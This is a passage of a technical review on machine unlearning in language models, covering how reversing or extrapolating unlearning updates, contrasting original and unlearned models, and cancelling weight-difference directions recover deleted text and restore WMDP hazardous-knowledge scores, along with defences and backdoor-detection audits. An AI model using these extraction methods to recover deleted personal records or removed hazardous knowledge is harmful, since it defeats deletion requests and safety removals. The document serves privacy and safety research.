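Some methods train the model to give a replacement answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest, which Maini and colleagues included in TOFU. It minimises the average of −log π_θ(ỹ|x), where x is a question from the forget set and ỹ is "I don't know" or a similar reply. Reversing such an update makes the refusal less likely. Whether it also makes the true answer more likely depends on which answers the original model already made likely.

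Suppose there are three possible replies, and the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.72, a wrong answer 0.27 and a refusal 0.01. Refusal training with a step size of 2 raises the logit of the refusal and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. Applying the reverse of that step to the original model raises the logit of the right answer most, because it is the likeliest reply, and its probability goes from 0.72 to 0.87. Reversing a gradient ascent step of the same size gives almost the same result, 0.88.

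If the first two numbers are swapped, the original model prefers the wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of only 0.27. Reversing gradient ascent raises that probability to 0.87, because the developer computed the update from the right answer. Reversing refusal training lowers it to 0.13. The training text contained only the question and a refusal, so reversing the update can make the model more confident in the answer it already preferred but can't correct that answer. An experimenter could use questions the original model gets wrong to distinguish these two effects.

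Some refusal methods do use the true answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with the refusal as preferred and the true answer as rejected. At the original model's weights, half of the DPO gradient pushes towards the refusal and half pushes away from the true answer. The push away from the true answer is gradient ascent at half strength, so reversing the update should strengthen that answer, as it does for gradient ascent.

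Shen and colleagues' LUNAR instead adds a fixed shift r to the activations for forget-set prompts. Under the same proportional assumption as for RMU, the state at s = −1 is h − r, which, unlike in RMU, keeps h at its original size. The model at s = −1 should be less likely than the original to say it can't answer, and might output information that the original contained but withheld. There is no reason to expect it to produce facts that the original lacked.

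### Memorising in order to forget

Huang and colleagues call their replacement for ascent model extrapolation (MOX). While training the memorisation model θmem on the forget set, they add a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. The unlearned model is then

θu = (1 + α)θ0 − αθmem

Here α is the distance moved, as a multiple of the length of the memorisation step. Without the penalty, the method is task-vector negation. Huang and colleagues tried five values of α on Llama2-7B.

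| α | TOFU forget quality | TOFU general performance | MUSE verbatim recall | MUSE retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0000 | 0.635 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0146 | 0.631 | 36.5 | 56.2 |
| 1 | 0.0182 | 0.636 | 27.7 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 0.0256 | 0.641 | 18.2 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.650 | 1.2 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 0.0319 | 0.642 | 0.8 | 49.5 |
| Retrained model | 1.0000 | 0.627 | 20.8 | 55.0 |

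Forget quality rises up to α = 4 and then falls by half. Only the value at 4 exceeds 0.05, the level that Zhang and colleagues treat as meaningful forgetting, and all five values are far from the retrained model's 1. On MUSE, recall at α = 2 is slightly below that of a model that never saw the articles, and at α = 4 it is almost zero. At least on MUSE, the largest steps overshoot that baseline.

The same table lists ordinary task vectors at 57.2 for verbatim recall, which is also the figure the MUSE paper reported for its own run. The difference between this score and the one with the retain penalty may therefore be due as much to the settings for training on the forget set as to the penalty.

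The sweep shows that a direction found by learning can be used for forgetting, at several times its original length, without wrecking a real language model. However, all five models are on the forgetting side of the original, so the sweep has no measurements at negative s. For MOX's own update, algebra identifies one such point, since s = −1/α gives θmem exactly, just as it gives the fine-tuned model for task vectors. With α = 4, that point is a quarter of the update's length from the original, in the reverse direction. At s = −1, the model would be four times as far from the original as training went, and the table doesn't show how that model would behave.

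Averaging does not hide the memorisation model either. In one version of MOX, the developer keeps a running average of the extrapolated models during training. Each is a reflection of a memorisation model, so s = −1/α gives the corresponding average of memorisation models. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes plain task-vector unlearning as training on the forget set until the model overfits, so reversing that update would give a model that has memorised the text even more thoroughly.

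Huang and colleagues report that memorising worsened forget quality, as expected. This is weak evidence about added leakage, because the original Llama2-7B already had a forget quality of 0.0000 and the test measures resemblance to a retrained model, not how much text an observer could extract. Huang and colleagues also compared ascent and descent on the forget set, at a range of strengths, while training on the retain set. Descent stayed closer to the original model and harmed general performance less at every strength, which is a reason to expect models on the memorising side to remain usable, at least when they reach it through training.

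Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, extrapolate beyond the unlearned model by multiplying a finished update by 1 + α, which puts the model at s = 1 + α. They aim to remove related facts from which a model could infer what it had forgotten, such as an insulin prescription that points to a patient's diagnosis. For 12 invented people, they found that gradient ascent on one set of facts also weakened a related set that was not used in training. They attribute this to the gradients of related facts pointing in similar directions.

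To first order, the same argument applies to reversing an update. If g_k is the gradient of the loss on a related fact, reversing an ascent update changes that loss by about −ηg_f·g_k, so a positive overlap means the model also gets better at the related fact. An observer could then learn more than the forget set contained. The size of this effect is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues increased α on the smallest TOFU forget set, forgetting first improved and then worsened with gradient ascent updates, but changed little with NPO updates. With 10% of the authors to forget, amplification brought only slight gains for three methods and none for the fourth, which they attributed to poor updates from the initial unlearning.

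### The line between the models, and the untested side

Cheng and Amiri give the most detailed measurements of how behaviour changes along the line. They evaluated 16 equally spaced points from the original to the unlearned model for gradient ascent with and without a retain term, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and RMU. The late onset of forgetting described earlier comes from these tests, in which verbatim recall fell before knowledge of the content.

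The late onset may be consistent with the first-order calculation, which predicts a change from the start, because a score can stay flat while probabilities move. In the two-answer illustration, the probability of the right answer falls steadily from 0.73 to 0.24, but it remains the likelier answer until 47% of the way. A benchmark that checks only which answer the model gives would show a sudden failure at that point. Recitation may fail first because it requires many correct words in a row, so a drop in the probability of a single word can spoil the passage.

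The same effect would hide changes on the other side of the original, where s is negative. A question that the original answers correctly will probably still count as correct at s = −0.2, even if the model has become much more confident. To detect stronger memorization, experimenters would need to measure the probability of the true text or use passages that the original has only partly memorized.

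Comparisons between unlearning methods would also need to account for the length of the update, Δ. Luong and Chen trained six methods at a range of learning rates for the same number of epochs. With NPO at the lowest rate, a membership test on the forgotten authors gave about the same result as before unlearning. At the highest rate, the test scored those authors as less familiar than people the model had never been trained on. Both unlearned models are at s = 1 by definition, but they are different distances from the original, so s = −1 is also a different distance from the original in each case. Reporting the size of Δ, or the rise in forget loss at s = 1, would make results comparable.

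*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also examined only models between the original and the unlearned one, using image classifiers. It found no useful unlearned model between the two, and the fully unlearned model was always the best. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* starts from the unlearned model and subtracts an unlearning direction from its hidden states, not its weights, to bring it back towards the original.

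No published experiment appears to have taken an unlearning update from gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or refusal training and evaluated the language model at negative s. The closest work is LEARN, a variant of the method in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). The original method removes a task by finding a component of the weights associated with it and subtracting that component. LEARN adds the component instead, which is s = −1 on the method's own line. LEARN is meant to teach or strengthen a task, and the paper predicts that it will improve performance with little effect on other knowledge. The paper did not test whether someone could use a published update to extract what the developer had removed.

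## Whether going past the original model extracts more than the original did

The best evidence on extrapolation comes from exaggerating the difference between the two models' predictions. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, a fuller version of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, did this for models retrained without the forget set. In every test, they extracted more of the removed text than they did from the original model alone, though the gain was close to zero for some unlearning methods.

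### What the attacker has to know

The attacker can get next-word probabilities from both models, either by downloading the weights or by using an API (a paid or public query service) that returns the probabilities.

The attacker also knows how each removed passage begins. This is the first half of each sentence for the MUSE news articles and the question for TOFU. For a set of medical notes, it is details such as the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit, which a relative or an employer might know. The attacker must produce the rest word for word.

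Wu and colleagues count a completion as exact when its ROUGE-L recall is 1. This only requires all the right words to appear in the right order, so a completion with extra words would also count.

### The guidance formula

Let p0 and pu be the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the next token, and let q be the distribution of next tokens in the forget set itself. If someone trained the unlearned model on the forget set again, its predictions would move from pu towards q. Wu and colleagues assume that the original model is part of the way along that path:

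p0 ∝ pu^(1−λ) · q^λ

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger the more thoroughly the original learned the forget set. Taking logarithms and solving for q gives

log q = log pu + w(log p0 − log pu), with w = 1/λ

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting w to 0 gives the unlearned model and setting it to 1 gives the original. Since λ is below 1, w is above 1, and the estimate of q lies past the original.

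The same expression equals log p0 + (1 − w)(log pu − log p0). If a model's outputs changed in proportion to its weights, the model at position s on the line would have log-probabilities log p0 + s(log pu − log p0), again up to a constant. The two match when w = 1 − s, so w = 2 corresponds to s = −1.

Wu and colleagues extrapolated outputs rather than weights, so their results apply to weight extrapolation only as far as the assumption of proportionality holds. Output extrapolation is also safer for the attacker because it runs only the two trained networks.

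Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the correct next word in a removed passage from 0.40 to 0.10, and a single wrong word has all the remaining probability both before and after.

| w | Matching s, if outputs are linear in the weights | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.80 |

The original model gives the wrong word a higher probability than the right one. But the wrong word became more likely when the developer removed the forget set, so the forget set can't be the reason for the word's high score. The right word's probability fell by three quarters, which suggests that the original model had learned it from the deleted text. Wu and colleagues always take the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so in this example the answer changes from wrong to right once w passes about 1.23.

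### Why the method needs a token filter

The formula raises the probability of tokens whose probability fell by a large factor during unlearning, and an unlikely token's probability can fall that much by chance. Suppose the right word, a plausible wrong word and a junk token have probabilities of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 before unlearning and 0.10, 0.895 and 0.005 after it. At w = 2 each token's score is p0²/pu, and rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives the right word 0.66, the plausible wrong word 0.14 and the junk token 0.21. The junk token rises from 5% to 21%, and would be the most likely of the three at w = 4, because unlearning cut its probability tenfold and the right word's only fourfold.

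Wu and colleagues therefore keep only tokens whose probability under the original model is at least γ times the probability of that model's most likely token. They borrowed the idea from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that also generates text from the difference between two models. Their default γ of 0.00001 is too low to remove the junk token in this example, although greedy decoding at w = 2 does not select it.

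The filter matters more for the tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no probability under either model. A token with a probability of one in a million before unlearning and one in ten trillion after it would score 10 at w = 2, compared with 1.6 for the right word, so greedy decoding would choose the wrong token. The filter excludes that token because its original probability is below the cutoff of 0.0000055.

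Values of γ between 0.00001 and 0.001 generally improved extraction, while larger ones hindered it. As γ approaches 1, only the original model's first choice passes the filter, so the comparison has no effect. The filter also limits the attacker to words that the original already considered possible. Going past the original therefore means re-ranking what it had memorised, using the second model to show which candidates depended on the deleted text.

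### Gains over the original model alone

With w = 1, the method reproduces the original model's greedy output exactly, because the most likely token always passes the filter. Comparing w = 1 with a higher value therefore directly tests whether going past the original helps. Wu and colleagues used w = 2 for Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and w = 1.4 for Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on a full dataset to get the original model, then separately fine-tuned the same pretrained model without a randomly chosen tenth of the data. The table shows the share of removed passages that the method completed exactly.

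| Removed text | Model | Unlearned model alone | Original alone (w = 1) | Both models (w above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.224 |
| MUSE news | Llama2-7B | 0.013 | 0.384 | 0.438 |
| TOFU answers | Phi-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
| TOFU answers | Llama2-7B | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| General biology sentences | Phi-1.5 | 0.009 | 0.069 | 0.192 |
| General biology sentences | Llama2-7B | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

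Exact unlearning works well against someone who has only the unlearned model, because they can extract almost nothing. In all six rows, someone with both models extracts more than they did from the original alone. On TOFU, where the forget set is about 400 question-and-answer pairs, the number of exact answers extracted for Phi-1.5 rose from roughly 28 to 48. Repeating the unlearning three times changed the rates by less than 0.01, so chance in the retraining doesn't explain the differences.

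For the medical test, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic patient notes with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later removed 100 of them. The original model alone completed 14 of the 100 exactly, and the two models together completed 21. Had the notes belonged to real patients, the deletion request would have made it possible to extract those seven extra notes. Average ROUGE-L recall rose from 0.320 to 0.457, so using both models also reproduced many of the other notes more accurately. However, seven notes is a small number to draw conclusions from, and the model had trained on the notes 11 times, compared with two or three times for the other datasets.

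An attacker could not easily tell which 21 completions were right, because wrong completions in the same format can look just as convincing and the attacker has no copy of the notes to check them against.

Two details of the comparison favour the method slightly. Wu and colleagues examined how the choice of w affects extraction by scoring completions of removed MUSE articles against the true text, which a real attacker doesn't have. But they used the same values on TOFU and the biology sentences and still found gains. The baseline is also a single greedy completion, and an attacker with only the original model could use a stronger attack. They tested one such attack, ETHICIST, which trains special input vectors to draw out memorised text. Combining it with the two-model comparison raised its score from 0.073 to 0.153.

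The gain depends on how well the original had memorised the text. With more rounds of training on the MUSE articles, the original completed more of them on its own, and the advantage of using both models shrank. The best value of w also fell, as the formula w = 1/λ predicts, because λ grows with training. Extrapolation helps most with half-memorised passages, where the right word is often the original's second or third choice. Wu and colleagues argue that well-trained models usually memorise text only partly, because developers stop training before the model memorises everything.

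Changing the size of the forget set made little difference. The method also worked when fine-tuning used LoRA instead of changing all the weights, and the extraction rate rose from 0.055 to 0.108.

### Much smaller gains after approximate unlearning

Wu and colleagues repeated the TOFU test on Phi-1.5 with approximate unlearning methods, stopping each run once the model's ROUGE-L score on the removed answers was no higher than the retrained model's. The original model on its own again completed 7.0% of the answers exactly.

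| Unlearning method | Exact completions with both models | Unlearned model's ROUGE-L score on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.120 | 0.567 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.090 | 0.516 |
| NPO | 0.080 | 0.282 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.080 | 0.293 |

The gain for plain gradient ascent is about one more answer out of 400. Two other variants, which penalised any change in predictions on the retain set, did no better (0.075 and 0.073).

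Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains to the damage unlearning did to the model. Most of these methods cut performance on the retain set by half or more, so the difference between the two models reflects general decline as well as the removed text. Ascent with retain training, the one method that left the model mostly intact, also produced the largest gain. This agrees with the earlier prediction that protecting a model's other abilities makes the reversed update more usable.

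But Wu and colleagues also used w = 1.2 for every approximate method and w = 2 for exact retraining, so they went only a fifth as far past the original model with the approximate methods. In the two-word example, w = 1.2 leaves the wrong word narrowly ahead, while w = 2 puts the right word far ahead. Some of the gap between exact and approximate unlearning may therefore come from the shorter step. Testing each method at a range of w values would separate the two explanations.

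Approximate updates do leave a mark on the removed text. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) averaged the same quantity, log p0 − log pu, over the words of an answer and measured how well it separates removed answers from retained ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a tenth of TOFU's authors removed from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 1.000 for NPO, 0.999 for RMU and 0.968 for ascent with a retain term, but only 0.623 for plain gradient ascent.

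An attacker who can tell which text was removed can't necessarily complete it. To complete a sentence, the attacker needs the right word to lose more probability than the wrong words that would also fit. An RMU update that scrambles the model's activations for a whole topic may lower the probabilities of all these words by similar amounts. The attacker could then tell from the difference between the models that the developer removed something about an author, but not where the author was born.

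### A follow-up that finds the opposite pattern

*TRACE* is the most direct successor, and its results on approximate unlearning are much worse for privacy. The method builds up whole texts without a known beginning and ranks them by

(PPLu − PPL0) / PPL0^A

where PPL0 and PPLu are a text's perplexity under the original and unlearned models. The top of the fraction favours text that unlearning made less likely, and the bottom favours text that the original finds natural.

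When the unlearned model's perplexity is much higher than the original model's, this is close to Wu and colleagues' formula, and for texts of equal length it gives roughly the same ranking as that formula with w = A/(A − 1). *TRACE* runs two rankings in parallel. In tests on MUSE, they worked well with starting values of A = 2 and A = 6, equivalent to w = 2 and w = 1.2. As a text grows longer, A rises and w moves back towards 1, so the search relies at first on the difference between the models and then increasingly on the text's fluency as measured by the original model.

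With Llama2-7B and eight TOFU texts removed by gradient ascent, this method recovered an average of 95% of the texts exactly. The same search recovered 29% when it ranked candidates by the original model's perplexity alone. With a retain term added to gradient ascent, the figures were 93% and 8%. The recovery rate fell with larger forget sets but was still 71% with 128 texts removed by gradient ascent.

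Those comparisons overstate how much the second model helps an attacker who already has a target. Much of the improvement from 29% to 95% may come from identifying the right texts, which an attacker can't do with the original model alone. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the attacker already has part of the right text and only has to complete it.

*TRACE* also uses the weights, taking its list of possible words from changes in the embedding rows. When it used only the two models' output probabilities, without that list, exact recovery of MUSE texts from a 1.1-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 55%. When that model had trained on the texts for one epoch fewer, recovery from outputs alone was 28%. More memorisation makes this attack stronger in absolute terms. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that more memorisation reduces their gain, because they measure the gain over extraction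 from the original model, which also improves with memorisation.

On 512-token texts from the WMDP corpora, *TRACE* more than doubled the ROUGE-L recall of Wu and colleagues' method with Llama2-7B, even though *TRACE* had no starting text and their method had the first ten words. *TRACE* also did better on a real-world knowledge benchmark when both methods got the same two to ten starting words. But all these tests used approximate unlearning, where Wu and colleagues had already found their method weak, and gave their method far less starting text than the half-passages it normally gets.

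Exact retraining greatly reduced the success of *TRACE*, which could still reconstruct a small fraction of the removed texts exactly, whereas Wu and colleagues had their best results with exact retraining. This is probably because retraining changes the embedding row of nearly every word in the retain set, so the list of candidate words no longer identifies the forget set. Wu and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the list because the known beginning already identifies the passage. Neither result shows that one kind of unlearned model is safe to publish alongside the original, since the safer choice depends on what the attacker already knows.

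Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that exact retraining leaves a difference an attacker can use. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* compares attacks that guess whether a developer removed a particular image. On chest X-rays, querying only the original model gave an accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance, while comparing its labels with those of a retrained model raised the accuracy to 0.813. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 0.505 to 0.937. An older attack that also compared labels did no better than chance on either dataset, so the gain depends heavily on how well the attacker uses the second model.

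### Whether attackers would have both models and the first words

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) disputes this research's premise that an attacker has both models, arguing that compliance normally requires the provider to overwrite the original at once. This is a fair objection for a model that has only ever run on the provider's servers, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

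Wu and colleagues answer that an API user may have tried to extract data before the deletion and saved the probabilities. That attacker is weaker than the one in their experiments. The formula needs the original model's probabilities for each new word given all the words chosen so far, but the attacker has them only for the continuations they requested at the time. Once the formula selects a word that the original had not generated, the attacker needs predictions for text they never submitted, and they can no longer query the original. Someone who had saved many alternative continuations could get further, but the published rates were measured with full access to both models at every step.

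The other assumption, that the attacker knows the beginning, may be easier to relax. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attacker who can only query the unlearned model and has some prompts that the developer did not ask the model to forget. The attacker tries to identify the people or things the model has forgotten and to reconstruct the prompts about them. Those prompts could serve as the beginnings Wu and colleagues' method needs, though an attacker would still need the original model to complete them.

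### Two defences and what they cost

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of making the difference between the models less informative, both on Phi-1.5 and the MUSE articles.

The first defence was to add unrelated text during retraining, on subjects including economics, law and physics, so that the two models would also differ for other reasons. Even with ten times as much unrelated text as removed text, which more than doubled the resources needed for retraining, extraction fell only slightly and stayed well above what the original model gave alone. This makes sense if the method depends on individual passages, because training on more economics text is unlikely to change which word a model predicts next in a news report about a flood.

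Their second defence was to add random noise to each training step, an idea from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence a model. Extraction fell steadily as the noise increased. At noise levels above 0.4, using both models extracted hardly more than using the original alone. But by then the retrained model had lost most of the benefit of retraining, and did barely better on the retain set than the pretrained model had before any fine-tuning.

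No change to the second model could have reduced extraction below the original model's own leakage, because an attacker can always ignore the second model and use w = 1. To reduce extraction further, the developer would have to stop the original from memorising the text.

### How far the result extends

Wu and colleagues did not test whether they had restored hazardous knowledge, although their third dataset is named WMDP. It consists of about 5,300 sentences from published papers on general biology, taken from the benchmark's retain corpus, which covers ordinary biology that a developer would want a model to keep. The score that rose from 0.069 to 0.192 on Phi-1.5 measures word-for-word completion of such sentences, not whether a model could answer the benchmark's questions about weapons. It would also be a poor measure of hazardous knowledge, since an attacker who wants a method does not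 need the exact wording.

In all these experiments, including those in *TRACE*, the model learned the removed text during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' two models also shared their pretrained weights, whereas two large models that a company pretrained separately would differ for many reasons besides the forget set. The test with unrelated data suggests that the method tolerates some extra differences, but it still used a shared starting point. The results apply better to a hospital or law firm that fine-tunes an open model on its records than to a laboratory that removes a subject from a model's pretraining.

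Model size is less of a limitation than the main table suggests. Wu and colleagues also tested Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, and the extraction rate tripled from 0.018 to 0.055, although both rates are low. The relative gains in the main table are mostly smaller for Llama2-7B than for Phi-1.5, but the two models also differed in amount of training and value of w, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. *TRACE* generally recovered more text from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters than from smaller ones, and attributes this to the larger models' greater capacity to memorise. All of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

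### The same arithmetic as an auditing tool

Developers can use the formula to look for problems in their own models. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this for changes made in post-training, the later stages in which a developer shapes a pretrained model's behaviour. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, takes the logits from before and after such a change and samples text from

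amplified = after + α(after − before)

with α above 0. The sign is the opposite of the one that an attacker on unlearning needs, because this formula goes past the newer model. Applied to an original model and its unlearned successor, it would exaggerate the forgetting, like a position of s = 1 + α on the line. Treating the unlearned model as "before" and the original as "after" gives Wu and colleagues' formula, with α = w − 1.

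Goodfire's results are independent evidence that exaggerating outputs can reveal behavior a model almost never displays. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on data that included 5% bad medical advice. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, it gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts, and exaggeration with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. Another model had a planted backdoor that made it repeat a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and α = 1 raised this to one in 50.

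A third test shows that the amplified model can go beyond anything in the training run itself. Goodfire studied a model during reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that a program can check. The model refused one harmful request every time before this stage, and complied once in 100 attempts by the end. Amplifying the change from the first 5% of the run made it comply once in 25 attempts.

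That test used α = 20, equivalent to w = 21, and the text was still coherent because the two models had barely begun to differ. Later in training, the same value would have been too large. Values of w, like values of s, are therefore not comparable between pairs of models, and the w = 2 that suited Phi-1.5 is not a general recommendation. Goodfire also warns that amplification can detect a behaviour but not measure how common it is, because the method is designed to make the behaviour more frequent.

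A developer could run the reversed version before publishing an unlearned model whose original is already public. Unlike an attacker, the developer has the forget set and can count the passages that can be extracted at w above 1 but not at w = 1.

Some audits could worsen the result of such a check. Tiwary and colleagues propose to prove deletion by training the unlearned model until the average gap, log p0 − log pu, reaches at least 6 on the removed answers, while keeping it near zero on retained ones. A gap of 6 means a word became about 400 times less likely. If the original gave a word a probability of 1% and its only rival 99%, a gap of that size would raise the word to 80% at w = 2. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights could in theory use this gap to extract the deleted data. They assume that the provider keeps the weights secret and filters what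 users see, and they warn that using the scheme on open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks.

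## Whether the knowledge is in the update or still in the unlearned model

Subtracting the whole update can't show whether the recovered knowledge came from the update or was still in the unlearned model, because it restores every weight the developer changed. Experimenters can learn more by cancelling a few of the update's main directions and leaving the rest of the unlearned model unchanged. If the model then gives the removed answers again, those directions were suppressing knowledge that the rest of the model still held.

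### What cancelling a direction can show

Take one weight matrix, W0 before unlearning and Wu after it. Singular value decomposition writes the difference as a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

ΔW = Wu − W0 = σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + …

When an activation h enters the layer, the first piece adds σ1(v1·h)u1 to the output. So v1 measures how closely the input matches some pattern, and u1 is the direction in which a match pushes the output.

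To cancel a direction u (a vector of length 1), an experimenter projects it out of the output a:

a → a − (a·u)u

If ΔW consists of a single piece, this removes the update's effect completely, because

(I − uuᵀ)Wu = (I − uuᵀ)W0

The layer then gives the original output minus its component along u. If ΔW has many pieces, any that the experimenter did not cancel still affect the output.

A projection only deletes information, and it applies the same operation to every prompt, so it can't supply a different answer to each question. If a model answers hundreds more questions after a projection, it must already have contained most of those answers. A failure to recover answers is harder to interpret, because the update may use more directions than the experimenter cancelled, the original model may have needed the cancelled direction to state the facts, or unlearning may have overwritten them.

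As an attack this is mostly redundant, because computing ΔW takes the original weights.

### Cancelling the main directions of an RMU update

Arditi and Chughtai ran a test of this kind when they partially recovered an RMU model's WMDP score. They found the direction to cancel by comparing the original and unlearned models on text about the removed subject. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, got similar results without such text by taking their directions from the singular vectors of the weight difference.

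| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Directions cancelled, cautious version | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| Directions cancelled, aggressive version | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

In the last row, the model regains 25.0 of the 32.5 points of biology accuracy that unlearning had removed (76.92%) and 6.1 of the 15.8 points of cybersecurity accuracy (38.61%). The paper describes these percentages as shares of the model's original performance, but they are shares of the accuracy it had lost. The MMLU score hardly changed, so a general improvement at exams does not explain the recovery.

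A short argument in the paper's appendix helps explain why a few directions can matter so much. If training adjusts a matrix using a single input v, every gradient step is some vector multiplied by vᵀ, so the sum of these steps still has rank one. Real training uses many inputs, but RMU gives all its hazardous texts the same kind of target, so their contributions should push the output in similar directions.

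The method intervenes only on prompts it flags as unusual. In a separate detection test, it flagged about a third of the prompts on the subjects RMU had removed, so some of the accuracy it did not restore may be due to questions it failed to flag.

Zhong and Raghunathan had much less success with a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. When asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, this model described a creature from a story called "Harry Huggins". After Zhong and Raghunathan cancelled the flagged directions, it correctly named the Harry Potter series and described a giant spider-like creature. But it also named R.L. Stine as the author and said the spider lived on the planet Hexaria.

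Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the difference to how the two models unlearned. RMU disrupts activations, whereas the Harry Potter model was trained on text with obfuscated facts, which they think changed its beliefs more deeply. This fits their finding that the method flagged 86% of Harry Potter prompts, far more than for RMU. The update's main directions therefore identified the topic well, even though cancelling them did not bring back the facts. Training on many separate falsehoods could produce a different small change for each one, and a few shared directions would not capture those changes. However, one garbled answer can't rule out that the true facts are still somewhere in the model.

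### How much of a multiple-choice gain is knowledge

WMDP scores a model by which of four answers it assigns the highest probability, so the model never has to write an answer. Cancelling a direction could therefore raise the score without making the model able to explain or use the knowledge it supposedly has.

An independent researcher checked this on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. Cancelling a direction raised the score of an RMU model from 28.0% to 53.9%, a variant of RMU from 34.3% to 57.9%, and an NPO model from 26.6% to 56.4%, although the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The researcher then read a sample of answers that the two RMU models wrote out.

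| Questions in the sample | Reasoning supports the answer | Text does not support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, answer changed after cancelling | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct before and after | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU variant, answer changed after cancelling | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU variant, correct before and after | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If only 40% of the RMU model's 25.9-point gain is genuine, the recovery is about 10 points, or 23% of what unlearning removed rather than 57%.

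That correction is probably too harsh. Even on questions the models got right all along, only 60% to 63% of the answers had sound reasoning. The original model contradicted itself about 7% of the time, so much of the incoherence is damage that cancelling one direction did not repair. Lucky guesses also lack sound reasoning, and a model that knows 38.5% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 53.9%, with nearly three in ten of its correct answers being guesses. The samples were also small.

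The criticism still applies to the 76.92% figure, which comes from the same kind of test. Zhong and Raghunathan show one case in which a fluent reply replaced nonsense, but they did not measure how often that happened. Their result is good evidence that RMU leaves a substantial amount of biology knowledge in the model, but it doesn't show that three quarters of the lost knowledge became usable again.

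### The dispute over LUNAR

Tests of LUNAR avoid this problem because they score written answers. Shen and colleagues subtracted the redirection vector described earlier to try to recover synthetic legal contracts. On a scale where 1 means every word of the right answer appears, the attacked Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B models both scored 0.000, and Qwen2-7B scored 0.160.

In 2026 a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) repeated the unlearning on Llama2-7B with contracts from the same benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion. The update to the edited matrix consisted almost entirely of one component, and projecting out that component's direction restored accuracy on the removed contracts to 1.00.

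Shen and colleagues' own mathematics explains why the update is so simple. LUNAR produces its fixed shift r by changing one matrix per edited layer, whose output should stay the same for retain-set inputs. They derive the best such matrix in closed form. Subtracting the original matrix from it leaves, apart from a small regularisation term,

ΔW = r wᵀ

where w·h is close to 1 for forget-set inputs and close to 0 for the others. An update of this form contains a detector for the contracts and an instruction to shift the output. It has nowhere to store their dates or prices.

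The attack that subtracts r handles training errors differently from the one that projects out r's direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one encoding a contract's date and the other lying along r. It starts at (2, 0.3), and LUNAR is meant to shift it by r = (0, 5), but training overshoots and leaves it at (2, 6.5).

| Operation | Result | Distance from the original activation |
|---|---|---|
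| Subtract r | (2, 1.5) | 1.2 |
| Project out the direction of r | (2, 0) | 0.3 |

Subtraction would work perfectly if training hit its target exactly, and it gets worse the further training misses. Projection loses the original's 0.3 along r, however large the overshoot. Neither can correct an error in the date coordinate. The red-teamer also took the direction from the weights that training produced, whereas Shen and colleagues subtracted the vector used as the training target.

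The comparison is also limited because Shen and colleagues edited three layers of Llama2-7B for their robustness tests, while the red-teamer edited only one. With several edited layers, errors left at one layer pass into the next, and the red-teamer acknowledges that such a model might be much harder to attack. The evidence comes from a single synthetic benchmark, and real knowledge may spread across more of a model's weights.

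The red-teamer also tried recovering the contracts without the original weights.

| Test | Needs the original weights | Share of removed answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | No | about 0.05 |
| Any of 16 sampled answers correct | No | about 0.30 |
| Cancelling a direction estimated from the unlearned model's behaviour | No | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding answers close to the right one | No | 0.60 |
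| Cancelling the update's top direction | Yes | 1.00 |

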